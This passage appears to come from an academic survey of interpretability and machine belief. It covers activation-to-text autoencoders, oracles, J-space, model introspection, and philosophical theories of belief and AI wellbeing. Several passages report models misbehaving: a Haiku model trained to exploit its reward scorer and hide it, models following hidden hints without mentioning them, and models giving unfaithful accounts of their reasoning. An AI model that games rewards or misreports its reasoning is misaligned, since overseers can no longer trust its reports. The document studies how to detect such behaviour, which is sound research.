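Šekrst and Geld argue that the reconstruction score can't show whether such claims are true, because a text can identify a state without explaining it. They imagine a description that lists some words that activate the state, such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", followed by a claim that the model is preparing to break bad news gently. The reconstructor may need only those words to find the right activation. Replacing the claim with one that the model is guessing the reader's social class would change the score only insofar as the new words changed the reconstruction. In the terms of Pierucci and colleagues, the text designates the state, but people easily mistake it for an interpretation.

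Chalnev points out that a verbaliser could do very well by copying the text the model had read. The reconstructor is a version of the same model, so reading that text would put it in nearly the same state. Chalnev's verbaliser does seem to guess at the text. For a story in which Alice gives apples to Bob, one description had Sarah giving away marbles. Even so, when Chalnev rebuilt 1,000 activations from their descriptions and looked for the nearest original to each, the nearest was the right one 95.7% of the time. Chalnev takes this to show mainly that converting activations to text and back works. Picking out one item from 1,000 requires only about 10 bits, so a description can get a great deal wrong and still identify the right activation.

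Denamganaï tested whether the score favours true descriptions over false ones. The correct description gave a closer reconstruction than a description of activations from another conversation in all 320 comparisons. In a harder test, a language model altered a single claim in each description, such as changing "trademark" to "copyright". The original then gave the closer reconstruction only 60.2% of the time. With 35 conversations, the margin of error includes 50%, the rate expected from guessing.

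Geometry explains why a false word lowers the score so little. The reconstruction already missed the activation by about 22 degrees, and changing one word moved it by 1.6 degrees, almost at right angles to the existing error. Pythagoras' theorem holds approximately for angles this small, so the new error is about √(22² + 1.6²), or 22.06 degrees. Light paraphrases that kept every claim true but changed more words added 1.78 degrees on average. A false description in the original words can therefore score higher than a true one in new words.

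A weakness of this experiment is that it treats the verbaliser's original description as true. Verbalisers often invent details, and where the original claim was also false, the comparison had no right answer, which would push the result towards 50%. The experiment also covers only claims that someone could check against the conversation. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found a similarly weak connection between truth and the score. On average, deleting true claims from a description worsened the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, though there were many exceptions.

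Descriptions can still follow an activation closely. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) added and subtracted the activations for single words, such as "king" minus "man" plus "woman". No text had produced the resulting activation, so the verbaliser couldn't succeed by guessing what the model had read. In four open models, between 80% and 87% of the descriptions contained the expected word ("queen" in this example), and they hardly ever contained the subtracted word. This is good evidence that verbalisers can name the concepts in an activation, but it doesn't show that they can explain what the model is doing with those concepts.

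Activation oracles, a related kind of model, answer questions about an activation instead of describing it freely. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports that their answers are often too vague to be wrong, and that when researchers ask for details, the oracles give made-up ones in a confident tone. Many of their successes also come from guessing the nearby text and paraphrasing it. *Building Better Activation Oracles* reports modest improvements from training data designed to discourage this.

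In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation of Language Model Internals*, Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026) looked for ways to tell when an oracle's answer is reliable. The best method was to list the possible answers in advance and have the oracle score each one. This helps little with an unfamiliar concept, because nobody would know to list it.

### What interventions can answer

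An intervention can test the part of a description that the reconstruction score does not test. Šekrst and Geld cite an experiment by Jack Lindsey and colleagues (2025) on Claude Haiku 3.5. The researchers asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and the model answered "Austin". An analysis of its internal features suggested that it had first identified the state as Texas. When the researchers replaced the feature for Texas with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". If the description of the feature had been wrong, the model would probably have answered something else.

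Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran a similar experiment with a prompt that offered Opus 4.6 a reward for even numbers, followed by a user's request for an odd one. The model nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, but the autoencoder's descriptions did. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and used the difference to alter the model's activation, as they had with the rabbit. The model then gave odd numbers more often than it did after a random change. The edit didn't mention odd numbers, so it can't have worked just by making a particular word more likely. The effect was fragile, however, and seems not to occur in the public version of the model.

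Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that the description captured the model's belief about its situation. Šekrst and Geld reply that the experiment shows only that the state affected the choice. The state could be a belief about the reward, a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards certain answers, and the edit would affect each of these in the same way. An intervention can therefore support a claim about a state's content without showing what attitude, if any, the system has to that content.

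Researchers can also plant something in a model and see whether the descriptions reveal it. In one test, they trained a version of Haiku 3.5 to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers and to conceal that it was doing so. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), an automated investigator that could use an autoencoder uncovered this motive in 12–15% of its attempts, compared with less than 3% for investigators with other tools. The autoencoder's descriptions evidently contained information that the other tools did not provide, though the investigator still failed most of the time.

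### The part of a network that is ready for words

Autoencoders try to describe the whole of an activation. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked instead for the part of it that a model is poised to put into words. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change to an activation at layer ℓ would affect the last layer, both at the same token t and at later tokens t′, averaged over 1,000 texts:

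J_ℓ = E[ ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t ], with t′ ≥ t

Multiplying J_ℓ by the matrix the model uses to score its next token gives one direction in the activations for each token in the vocabulary. An activation that extends far in the direction for "spider" tends to make the model more likely to write "spider", now or later. The averaging removes effects that depend on one particular text.

Gurnee and colleagues use the term *J-space* for the set of activations that one can build from a few of these directions, usually no more than 25. At any layer, the J-space part of an activation accounts for at most 10% of the variance, but it has a large effect on what the model can report and work out. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". The direction for "spider" was active in its middle layers, although the word appeared in neither the prompt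 nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the "spider" direction with the one for "ant", the answer changed to "6".

In a larger test of 90 such questions, the researchers found the activation pattern for each unspoken intermediate concept without using the lens, then split it into a part inside J-space and a part outside. Replacing only the inside part with the corresponding part of another concept's pattern changed the answer to match 61% of the time, although the inside part carried only 10–15% of the pattern's variance. Replacing the outside part worked 28% of the time, and 6% when they also stopped the change from spreading into J-space. An autoencoder's description could therefore leave out everything in J-space, still score around 0.9, and miss most of what the model used in its reasoning.

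The network also uses information that isn't in J-space. Sonnet 4.5 can continue a passage and break its lines at about the right width, which requires keeping track of the number of characters. No numbers appeared in J-space while it did this. When the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers did appear, and changing them changed the answer but not where the model broke its lines.

At least 90% of an activation lies outside J-space, but some of that can still be expressed in English. For example, the length of a line is easy to state, and the model can state it when asked. J-space covers what a model is ready to put into words at a given moment, which is much less than what a language can express. Anthropic's autoencoders recover 60–80% of the variance, so their descriptions must draw on much that lies outside J-space.

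The lens also can't find alien concepts, because each of its directions corresponds to an existing token. It even misses familiar concepts that take several tokens to write. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* distinguishes J-space from the model's actual working space, which J-space at best approximates. The lens may not work on every model, since *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* reports an unsuccessful attempt on a much older one.

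### A model's account of its own working

The simplest way to get an English description of a model's state is to ask the model. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude Haiku 3.5 how it had added 36 and 59, it described the method taught in school, which is to add 6 and 9, carry the 1, then add the tens. Its internal features showed that one group of features had estimated the rough size of the sum, while another had computed the last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. Combining the two gave 95. The model had presumably learned to explain addition from explanations people had written, and nothing in its training required the explanation to match its own method.

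People make similar mistakes. Šekrst and Geld describe an experiment from 2005 in which participants chose the more attractive of two faces. The researchers sometimes secretly swapped the pictures, and many participants then gave reasons for choosing the face they had actually rejected. But the psychologists Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued that people are more reliable when they report information they are attending to than when they explain why they did something.

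Language models may show the same division. Gurnee and colleagues told a model that someone might have implanted a thought in its activations, and asked what it noticed. When they added the direction for a concept such as "lightning" to its activations during the question, it named the concept in most trials. In another experiment, Claude Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, and 21, 42 and 49 became prominent in J-space in that order. A model might therefore report correctly that it had reached 42 on the way to 49, and still give a false account of how it multiplied 21 by 2.

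In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) consider this untrained ability too unreliable and train models to describe the features that sparse autoencoders find. Their best model's descriptions matched existing labels for 52% to 81% of new features, depending on the test set. The labels are guesses based on the texts that activate each feature most strongly, so a match doesn't show that a description is correct.

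Many models now write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. Unlike an explanation given afterwards, this reasoning can affect the answer, because it becomes part of the model's input. Researchers call the reasoning *faithful* if it reflects how the model reached its answer. Šekrst and Geld recount experiments in which researchers cut the reasoning short or inserted errors into it. The models often gave the same answer anyway, so in those cases the answer can't have depended on the missing or altered steps. When other researchers put a misleading hint in the prompt, models followed it without mentioning it in their reasoning.

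An autoencoder can sometimes supply information that a model's own account leaves out. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491 and a tool they had rigged to return 492. The model answered 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The autoencoder's descriptions of the model's activations suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the tool and had relied on its own answer. A separate analysis of the model's features supported this interpretation.

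When Anthropic announced its autoencoders in May 2026, it advised reading their descriptions for general themes and confirming important findings by other methods. It said the autoencoders take too much computation for large-scale monitoring because they write hundreds of tokens for every activation. The company had used them to examine its models Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview before deployment, and it was working to make them more reliable and reduce the computation they need.

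## What it takes for a machine's state to be a belief

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed Claude Opus 4.6's behavior by altering a state that seemed to concern a reward, but their experiment did not show whether that state was a belief. The answer depends on what a belief is. Philosophers developed their theories of belief for people and animals, and the theories differ mainly in how much they require inside the believer.

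### A stored content in the right role

Representationalists hold that someone believes that P if she has an internal state with the content P that plays the role of a belief. In Fodor's version, these states must be true or false, they must have effects, and the generalisations of everyday psychology must be largely true of them. One example is that people tend to do what they think will get them what they want.

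Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, apply these conditions to language agents, programs that give a language model a memory and have it make plans. In 2023 Joon Sung Park and colleagues built such agents for a simulated town, Smallville. Each agent has a file of sentences about what it has observed, and a language model rates their importance, draws general conclusions from them and plans the agent's day. One agent began with the goal of giving a Valentine's Day party. It invited the other residents, asked them what they would like to do there, and used their answers in its plans. The sentences in its file can be true or false, and they affect what it does roughly as beliefs and desires affect what people do. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini conclude that such agents have beliefs in Fodor's sense and that they think in English.

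A sentence in a file is not always a belief, just as a diary may contain things its owner no longer believes. The file in Smallville affects what an agent does only because a language model reads it. If the file contained "The café is open" and the model kept planning as if the café were closed, the file would be a poor guide to what the agent believed. So we also need to know whether the model's own states can be beliefs.

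Goldstein and Levinstein think this question is easier to answer under representationalism than under theories based only on behaviour, because researchers can examine everything inside a model. They argue that a model's activations represent the world, but are less sure that these representations play the role of beliefs. A state that affected the model's answers under one wording of a question but not another would be more like the inert grids Lepori and colleagues found than like a belief.

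### Dispositions, with and without feelings

Dispositionalists hold that a belief is a disposition to act in certain ways. In Robert Stalnaker's 1984 version, someone who believes that P is disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy her desires if P and her other beliefs were true. Someone who desires that P is disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring P about if her beliefs were true. Each definition refers to the other, so a single action seldom reveals a belief. A woman carrying an umbrella may expect rain and want to stay dry, or expect sun and want shade.

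This theory doesn't require a believer to have any particular internal machinery. The agent with the party qualifies as a believer, and on some versions of the theory, so would much simpler systems that respond to changes in their surroundings in ways that promote their goals.

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel counts dispositions to feel and to infer as part of belief. On his view, someone who believes there is beer in the fridge is disposed to look there when she wants one, to conclude that there is beer in the house, and to feel surprised if the fridge is empty. A machine that felt nothing would lack part of this pattern, so it could be at most a borderline believer. Schwitzgebel thinks people are often borderline cases too, for instance when what they sincerely say conflicts with how they behave. Chalmers suggests that we might describe a language model the same way when its answer to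 a question changes with the prompt. Moore and Botterill (2023), in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, argue that adding dispositions to feel and to infer doesn't save dispositionalism. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini doubt that belief requires feelings, because we could plausibly know that aliens who contacted us had beliefs before we knew whether they were conscious.

A theory based only on behaviour has the opposite problem, because too many systems would count as having beliefs. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine with a stored reply to every possible conversation of up to an hour. It would be disposed to talk exactly like an intelligent person, but it would only be looking up replies, and few people would say it had beliefs. A dispositionalist can exclude the machine by also requiring the right dispositions to move from one internal state to another, but this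 brings the theory much closer to representationalism.

### Beliefs as the best explanation of behaviour

Interpretationists, such as Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson, hold that a system has beliefs and desires if these explain its behaviour well. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024), Lederman and Mahowald say a good explanation should make accurate predictions, cover a wide range of circumstances, and be easy to derive predictions from. Explaining an apple's fall by its desire to reach the ground predicts very little, because we have no independent way to tell when the apple has this desire. Knowing that a friend wants coffee lets us predict a great deal about what they will do, and far more easily than we could with atomic physics.

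Suppose a user tells a language model that Lu is a professor of French history. If the model believes this, we can expect it to write that Lu teaches students and reads French. Calculating its output from the weights would be more accurate, but no one could do it by hand. Treating the model as having a belief can be useful even when it makes something up. If it writes, without any evidence, that Lu teaches at Harvard, we can predict that it will put Lu's office in Cambridge. If it put the office in a different city each time, attributing the belief to it would no longer help us predict what it writes. Lederman and Mahowald think that if the model were this inconsistent about everything, interpretationists should conclude that it has no beliefs.

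Lederman and Mahowald find further evidence in names that models invent. When they asked GPT-4 to choose a historical person and write about that person under a made-up name, it wrote about a "Marion Starlight" whose life matched Robespierre's. The name can't have got this reference from the training text, because nobody there used it for Robespierre. On a standard theory, introducing a name requires an intention to refer to someone, which the model would have if it had beliefs, desires and intentions. Lederman and Mahowald treat the example as some evidence that the model has them, although they have some sympathy with the view that the new name refers to nobody.

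Role-play is a problem for this view. A model asked to play someone who believes the Earth is flat may answer a hundred questions consistently in that role. The hypothesis that it believes the Earth is flat then meets all three criteria, but only until another user asks about the Earth's shape and the model says it is round. Goldstein and Levinstein think this kind of instability may be the most serious threat to the idea that language models have beliefs.

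They suggest two replies. One is that each conversation produces a separate agent, so the agent playing chess today has no interest in the poetry another wrote yesterday. But this would also seem to give real beliefs to a flat-Earth character the model plays, and we don't think an actor's performance creates a new believer. The other reply is that the model has one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and doesn't believe everything it writes. To test that, researchers would need evidence, apart from the model's answers, of what it believes, and behaviour alone may not provide it.

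Stable belief also seems to require a capacity for action. Goldstein and Levinstein observe that a person who only ever wrote text could still have beliefs and desires, and that coding agents now carry out long plans, test the results and revise what fails. But users set the agents' goals, many agents start each session with no memory of the last, and training may have given them a mix of tendencies rather than coherent desires. Goldstein and Levinstein therefore leave the question open. The point about users seems the weakest of the three, because an employee can want to finish a task that her manager chose.

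Interpretationists also have to explain why a marionette has no beliefs, however lifelike its movements. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini answer that the puppeteer's thoughts about each movement explain that movement. They think the same is true of characters in novels and of companies. When Microsoft sues a competitor, some lawyer has decided that it will. A language model is usually different, because its developers have no thoughts about the particular answer it is going to give.

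### Language and the grasp of error

Davidson thought that a creature without language could have no beliefs. In *Rational Animals* (1982) he discussed a dog that chases a cat towards an oak tree. The cat runs up a nearby maple instead, and the dog barks at the oak. We would like to say that the dog believes the cat is up the oak. The oak is also the oldest tree in sight, and Davidson asked whether the dog believes that the cat is up the oldest tree. He thought that thinking of something as a tree requires many general beliefs about trees, and that nothing the dog does shows that it has them.

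Davidson also argued that believing something requires understanding that one could be wrong. Suppose a man thinks there is a coin in his pocket, then finds the pocket empty and is surprised. Davidson understood surprise as recognizing that what one believed was false, so the man needs the concept of belief to be surprised. Davidson thought people get this concept by communicating. Two speakers who respond to the same object, and to each other, can discover that they disagree about it and learn to distinguish how it is from how it seems to one of them.

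Belief probably doesn't require all of this. Babies can notice that the number of dots in a picture has changed, presumably without having to think "I was wrong." If a creature can correct its view of the world without thinking about its own beliefs, Davidson has described a more sophisticated ability than belief.

Unlike Davidson's dog, language models can write at length about oaks and about mistaken beliefs, but they may lack the shared world that speakers talk about. In *Talking About Large Language Models*, Shanahan (2022) argued that a system could predict the word "Burundi" in a sentence about Rwanda's southern neighbour without knowing where Burundi is, just as someone can know that "little" follows "Twinkle, twinkle" without knowing any fact about stars. Shanahan held that nothing can have beliefs about the world unless it can revise them in light of evidence from it.

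*LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (Downes, Forber and Grzankowski, 2024) objects that describing models as token predictors leaves out important explanations. If one model has learned to answer questions about baseball and another to give advice on baking, the fact that both predict tokens doesn't explain why the first is good on pitchers of the 1970s and bad on how to whisk an egg.

In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), Shanahan answered that he had never meant that models are only predictors. He asks when it is appropriate to use the word "belief", and he thinks this is a matter of degree. We ordinarily use the word in situations where, for example, someone goes to see whether a pot is full of water and then reports back. A bare language model does nothing until someone builds it into a larger system, and a simple chatbot can't go and look at the pot. The word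 is more appropriate for systems that take in images, search the web or run code, and more appropriate still for robots.

A woman who can't leave her bed can't inspect the pot either, but she can still have beliefs about it if someone tells her it is full. Shanahan could reply that she has looked into other pots before. But by his own standard, many current systems are better candidates for having beliefs than the chatbots of 2022. For example, a coding agent that runs a test, reads the error message and corrects the program has found something out and changed its behaviour.

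Goldstein and Levinstein discuss a related argument by the philosopher Grace Helton that a believer must be able to change a belief given strong evidence against it. A model's weights stay fixed after training, but a user can correct the model during a conversation, and its later answers will usually take account of the correction. Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that even if Helton is right, the model could have occurrent beliefs in its activations, though the lasting representations in its weights might not count as beliefs. Such a believer would be strange by human standards, since at any given moment a person is thinking about almost none of what she believes.

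### Starting from what ChatGPT does

In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) start from an observation about ChatGPT rather than from any of these theories. They observe that when someone asks it for the capital of France, it understands the question and answers it. They add that whatever reliably answers questions on a subject knows things about it, and that whatever knows something also believes it. Answering is also an action, and they hold that actions come with intentions and intentions come with goals. They conclude that ChatGPT is a complete linguistic and cognitive agent, though they take no position on whether it is conscious.

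According to *Deflating Deflationism* (2025), most writers defend or deny one mental capacity at a time, but Cappelen and Dever are an exception. Their position is bolder than in their earlier work on alien content, which allowed that AI systems might have no beliefs.

They reject the inference from "ChatGPT predicts text" to "ChatGPT just predicts text". Similarly, a hundred-dollar bill is made of dyed linen and cotton, but it is also worth a hundred dollars. They also don't think that strange mistakes show that ChatGPT has no mind, since children make plenty of them.

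The first step of Cappelen and Dever's argument is the most doubtful. If "answers" applies only to something that understands, sceptics won't accept that they have observed ChatGPT answering. If it applies more loosely, a calculator answers questions too, and answering doesn't imply knowledge or belief. Observers can be mistaken even if, as Cappelen and Dever insist, they are neither speaking loosely nor pretending when they describe ChatGPT this way. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) agrees with Cappelen and Dever that traditional theories of mind contain human-centred assumptions, but also holds that people's judgements about chatbots reflect such assumptions. If so, the observation that ChatGPT answers questions is not a neutral place to start.

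### Beliefs that nobody can state

Whichever theory we accept, we have to complete the phrase "believes that" to report a belief. In 1979 the philosopher Stephen Stich took our inability to do this for a dog as a reason to doubt that it has beliefs at all. He accepted that a dog has states that work much like beliefs, since perception produces them and they combine with desires to cause action. But a belief is always a belief that something is the case, and a dog knows so little about bones that no sentence of ours seems to express exactly what it thinks about one. Beck instead attributes this difficulty to the format of animal thought.

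Stich later explained why the two might be connected. In 1983 he proposed that when we report that someone believes that P, we compare her state to the one that would lead us to say "P" ourselves. He described Mrs. T, an elderly woman who was losing her memory. She could still say that President McKinley was assassinated, but she no longer knew whether he was dead or what an assassination was. By then her state was so unlike ours that it seems wrong to call it the belief that someone assassinated McKinley. On this account, a state that resembled none of ours closely enough would have no content that we could report.

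Other philosophers compare "that"-clauses to numbers on a scale. Paul Churchland pointed out, also in 1979, that "believes that P" has the same form as "has a temperature of *n* degrees", and Robert Matthews later developed the comparison in *The Measure of Mind* (2007). We use the number 20 to pick out the state of a room at 20°C because the order of the numbers matches the order of the temperatures. The room doesn't contain the number, and Fahrenheit uses 68 for the same state. Some facts about the numbers also correspond to nothing in the room. Although 40 is twice 20, a room at 40°C is not twice as hot as one at 20°C.

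On this view, a "that"-clause identifies a belief by its relations to other possible beliefs, such as those it supports and those it rules out. The belief itself may not have the clause's subject-predicate structure. A machine's state may be a belief even if no clause fits it, just as Antarctic air at −60°C has a temperature even though a mercury thermometer can't measure it, because mercury freezes at about −39°C.

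The two views give different results for the data-mining system that Cappelen and Dever imagined, which detects an unknown factor in people who die young. If the system only turns on a red light, it is hardly a believer on either view. But suppose a hospital connects it to more equipment. When it detects the factor in patient 12, it sends a doctor, raises its estimate of the risk to other patients on the ward, and orders a blood test. If the result counts against the factor, it recalls the doctor and lowers its estimates.

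For Stich, the difficulty is that we can't complete the sentence "The system believes that patient 12 …". "Is in danger" is too broad, and "is gloobish" only names what we don't understand. On the measurement view, "is gloobish" may be good enough. The state we report this way supports "Someone on the ward is gloobish", rules out "Nobody on the ward is gloobish", and leads the system to send a doctor. We can use the report to predict what the system will do without knowing what is wrong with the patient.

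The measurement view handles this case better. Suppose a year later, doctors identify the factor as a disease and name it. We could then complete the sentence, but nothing inside the system would have changed. It would be odd if the doctors' discovery had given the system a new belief.

However, a scale works only for things with the right kind of order. No single number can specify a colour, because colours vary in hue, brightness and saturation. Similarly, the states of Cappelen and Dever's imagined map-making machine may not support or rule out one another as sentences do. "That"-clauses would then be the wrong kind of scale for them, not just an imprecise one. The existence of a temperature scale also doesn't show that a given thing has a temperature. So the measurement view removes one reason to deny that the hospital's system has beliefs, but an argument that it does have them must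 rest on what its states do.

### A log of a machine's thoughts

Chalmers's generalised propositional attitudes don't require a mind, and they are more general than ordinary beliefs and desires in two ways. The attitude can be any state that works as a model of the world, a goal or a probability, even if it differs from human belief or desire. Its object can be a map or a set of possible worlds as well as a proposition structured like a sentence. Chalmers thinks there are several notions of belief, and that disputes about which systems *really* believe are partly about words. But he expects even generalised attitudes to fit together, so that a system tends to act in ways that would achieve its goals if its model of the world were accurate.

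He proposes that researchers build a *thought log*, a running record of a system's attitudes. His example is a chess program, for which a very simple log might look like this:

| Attitude | Content |
|---|---|
| Goal | Win the game |
| Judgement, credence 0.8 | Moving the queen to f8 will win |
| Goal | Move the queen to f8 |
| Action | The queen moves to f8 |

Chalmers takes the idea from the philosopher David Lewis, who in 1974 asked how we could work out a man's beliefs and desires from all the physical facts about him. Lewis suggested recording each attitude's strength and time, and a sentence giving its content. For a machine, we would start from its weights, its activations and facts about its environment. No log could be complete, because anyone who believes that P arguably also believes that P or Q, for every Q. Chalmers would therefore record only the attitudes that are active at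 the time, or the most important ones.

He also wants to allow for propositions that neither our language nor the machine's can express. These would need new notation, which might capture them only imperfectly. For the hospital's system, an entry might read "Judgement, credence 0.9: patient 12 has property G", with a link to the internal state that detects G. A doctor could use this entry to predict what the system would do next, but she could not learn from it what was wrong with the patient.

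Some existing methods can produce a few entries of a more ordinary kind. Jiahai Feng and colleagues (2024) trained one probe to find names in a model's activations, another to find countries, and a third to match the names with the countries. If a text described Greg as living in Italy, the combined probes could output "LivesIn(Greg, Italy)". But they can output only the kinds of proposition the researchers chose in advance, so they would never detect property G. They also don't distinguish beliefs from goals.

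### More than one correct log

*Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?* raises a problem for thought logs that comes from Quine and Davidson. Several incompatible sets of beliefs and desires may make equally good sense of everything a system does. If so, the log's contents depend partly on who writes it.

A small calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose a delivery robot decides whether to put a cover over a parcel by choosing the action with the lowest expected cost:

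expected cost of an action = Σ P(s) × C(action, s)

Here P(s) is the robot's credence in each state of the weather, s, and C is how bad it would be, by the robot's own goals, to take that action in that weather. Two interpretations of the robot are:

| | First interpretation | Second interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Credence in rain | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Cost of no cover in rain | 10 | 4 |
| Cost of no cover in dry weather | 0 | 0 |
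| Cost of a cover in rain | 1 | 0.4 |
| Cost of a cover in dry weather | 1 | 1.6 |
| Expected cost of no cover | 2 | 2 |
| Expected cost of a cover | 1 | 1 |

The robot uses the cover on both interpretations. Testing it with other choices wouldn't distinguish them, as long as the second interpretation says the robot minds every outcome 0.4 times as much in rain and 1.6 times as much in dry weather as the first does. The first interpretation seems more natural because it is strange to mind a cover four times as much in dry weather as in rain. But that is an assumption about which desires are sensible, and it may not hold for a machine.

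Lewis's approach has an advantage here over one that considers only behaviour. If researchers found a number inside the robot that stood at 0.2, rose when clouds appeared, and fed into many decisions, they would have a reason to prefer the first interpretation. They would still need a theory of content to treat the number as a credence in rain. Defenders of interpretationism sometimes reply that rival interpretations are as harmless as Celsius and Fahrenheit, but that is true only if we know how to convert one into the other. Someone using the robot's log to decide whether to take an umbrella would care whether the entry for rain was 0.2 or 0.5.

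Two systems can also have the same log but work differently. One chess program might give the queen move a credence of 0.8 because it has calculated the next ten moves, and another because the position resembles many that it has seen. Their logs would be identical, but the second program might fail badly in an unusual position. Chalmers accepts that algorithmic explanations often predict better than explanations based on attitudes, but he values the attitude-based ones because people can understand them and they give a system's reasons. He also suggests adding a *mechanism log*, which would record the process behind each attitude and so distinguish the two programs.

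### From desires to wellbeing

Whether machines have beliefs and desires could affect how people ought to treat them. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that some existing systems may have wellbeing, meaning that things can go well or badly for them in a way that matters morally. On one popular theory, a life goes well to the extent that one gets what one wants, so if the agent in Smallville really wants its party to succeed, a successful party is good for the agent. Other theories count knowledge and achievement among the things that make a life go well, and knowledge requires belief. Theories that base wellbeing on pleasure give less support to the idea that machines have wellbeing, unless pleasure consists in having one's desires satisfied or in something similar.

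Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think that language agents might be conscious, but they reject the common view that nothing can be good or bad for a being that isn't. If someone's wish comes true while she is in a dreamless sleep, her life may improve without any change in her experience. They also imagine a being that behaves just like a person but experiences nothing. Giving it a single, unchanging experience of whiteness would make it conscious, but it is hard to see why this would make satisfying its desires good for it if it wasn't before. An opponent could accept both points and reply that only desires that involve feeling matter for wellbeing. On that view, whether the agent in Smallville achieves its goal makes no difference to its wellbeing.

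Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think it is likely enough that some machines have wellbeing that people should be very cautious, though they don't claim to have proved it. They also think it would be wrong to make an AI system worse off without some benefit that outweighs the harm.

An argument from a machine's desires to its wellbeing needs more than generalised attitudes. A thermostat has a goal in Chalmers's sense, but nobody wrongs it by keeping the room from reaching the set temperature. Anyone making the argument therefore has to say which goals are real desires. Researchers who only want to predict what a system will do can put that question aside. The content of the desires matters too. If a machine had a desire that no human sentence could express, people might have good evidence that it wanted something without knowing what would satisfy it.

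## Whether language models' states behave like beliefs

Theories of belief differ on what must be going on inside a believer, but researchers who can read and change a model's activations can check whether any state there functions as a belief. The philosophers Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein set out four conditions for this in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*. They were looking for an internal state that differs between sentences the model treats as true and those it treats as false, and that helps determine what the model writes. A state can meet each condition to a greater or lesser degree.

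### Accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use

*Accuracy* requires the mark to be right most of the time on questions the model should be able to answer. The mark passes if a probe can use it to sort sentences like "Paris is in France" from sentences like "Penguins can fly", and fails if the probe does no better than chance. Herrmann and Levinstein include this condition because true beliefs are supposed to help explain why models do so many tasks well. But only settled questions can be used as a test, and most settled truths are also things that most Westerners believe and anyone can verify online, so a state that tracked popular opinion would pass too.

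*Coherence* requires the mark to be consistent with logic and meaning. If the probe gives "Paris is in France" a probability of 0.95, it should give "Paris is not in France" about 0.05 and "Paris is in France and Proust was French" no more than 0.95. It should also give similar probabilities to "The cup is to the right of the dog" and "The dog is to the left of the cup", which mean the same thing. Researchers can test coherence without knowing which sentences are true. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but the probabilities of "even" and "odd" should add up to 1.

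*Uniformity* requires that the same method of reading truth from a model's internal states work across subjects. A direction in the activations fails this condition if it separates truths from falsehoods about cities but not about plants. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found in 2023 that the direction can differ even between positive and negative statements about cities, which is some evidence against uniformity. Herrmann and Levinstein admit that they include this condition partly for researchers' convenience. A model that tracked truth differently for each subject would still have beliefs in some sense, but they would be very hard to find.

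*Use* requires the mark to affect what the model writes in the way a belief would. Suppose a model advises someone going out in the rain to take an umbrella, and researchers then shift its activation for "Umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood. The mark passes if the model now recommends a newspaper instead, and fails if the advice stays the same. Most cases are less clear, because what a belief does depends on the believer's goals. For example, a liar needs to know the truth as much as an honest speaker does, but will say something different.

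### Truth probes and the word "not"

The conditions came partly out of a failure. In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell reported that probes could use a model's activations to distinguish true statements from false ones. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) rebuilt the method on Meta's LLaMA 30B. They trained probes on labelled statements about subjects such as animals, cities and inventions, and tested them on a subject left out of the training. Then they negated the test statements, so that "The earth orbits the sun" became "The earth doesn't orbit the sun".

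| Test statements | Scientific facts | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| Original statements | 81–83% right | 72–77% right |
| Negated, with no negations in training | 37–41% | 43–56% |
| Negated, with the originals and some other negations in training | 53–60% | 57–63% |

The ranges cover probes at three layers. About half of the negated statements were true, so guessing would get about 50% right, and five of the six probes trained without negated statements did worse. A probe that ignored "not" completely would have got fewer than 20% of the negated facts right, so these probes were not just ignoring the word. But they had evidently learned some feature that matches truth in plain positive statements and diverges from it elsewhere.

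A method that Collin Burns and colleagues published in 2022 uses no labels. It trains a probe on pairs consisting of a statement x⁺ and its negation x⁻, and makes the following penalty as small as possible on average:

(1 − p(x⁺) − p(x⁻))² + min{ p(x⁺), p(x⁻) }²

The first term pushes the two probabilities to add up to 1, and the second stops the probe from giving 0.5 to everything. But a probe that gives 1 to every sentence without "not" and 0 to every sentence with it gets no penalty, although its output doesn't depend on whether the sentence is true. Burns and colleagues had adjusted the activations to prevent this, but on Levinstein and Herrmann's data the probes learned this solution anyway.

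Researchers train newer probes on negated statements too. Germans Savcisens and Tina Eliassi-Rad introduced one that sorts statements into true, false and neither, and about half of the statements in its data are negated. This should prevent the 2023 failure, though perhaps not a similar failure with another construction missing from the data. In *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) used this kind of probe to test coherence. They checked whether the probabilities for two statements, x and B, and for "Given x, B" could all belong to one consistent set. At most 0.21% of these triples were exactly consistent for any model and subject. But the typical correction needed was small, about 1.5 percentage points for statements about cities and 5 to 6 points for those about medicines and the meanings of words. Some of this near-coherence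 may come from the probe, since the researchers had trained it on conditionals that they labelled by logical rules.

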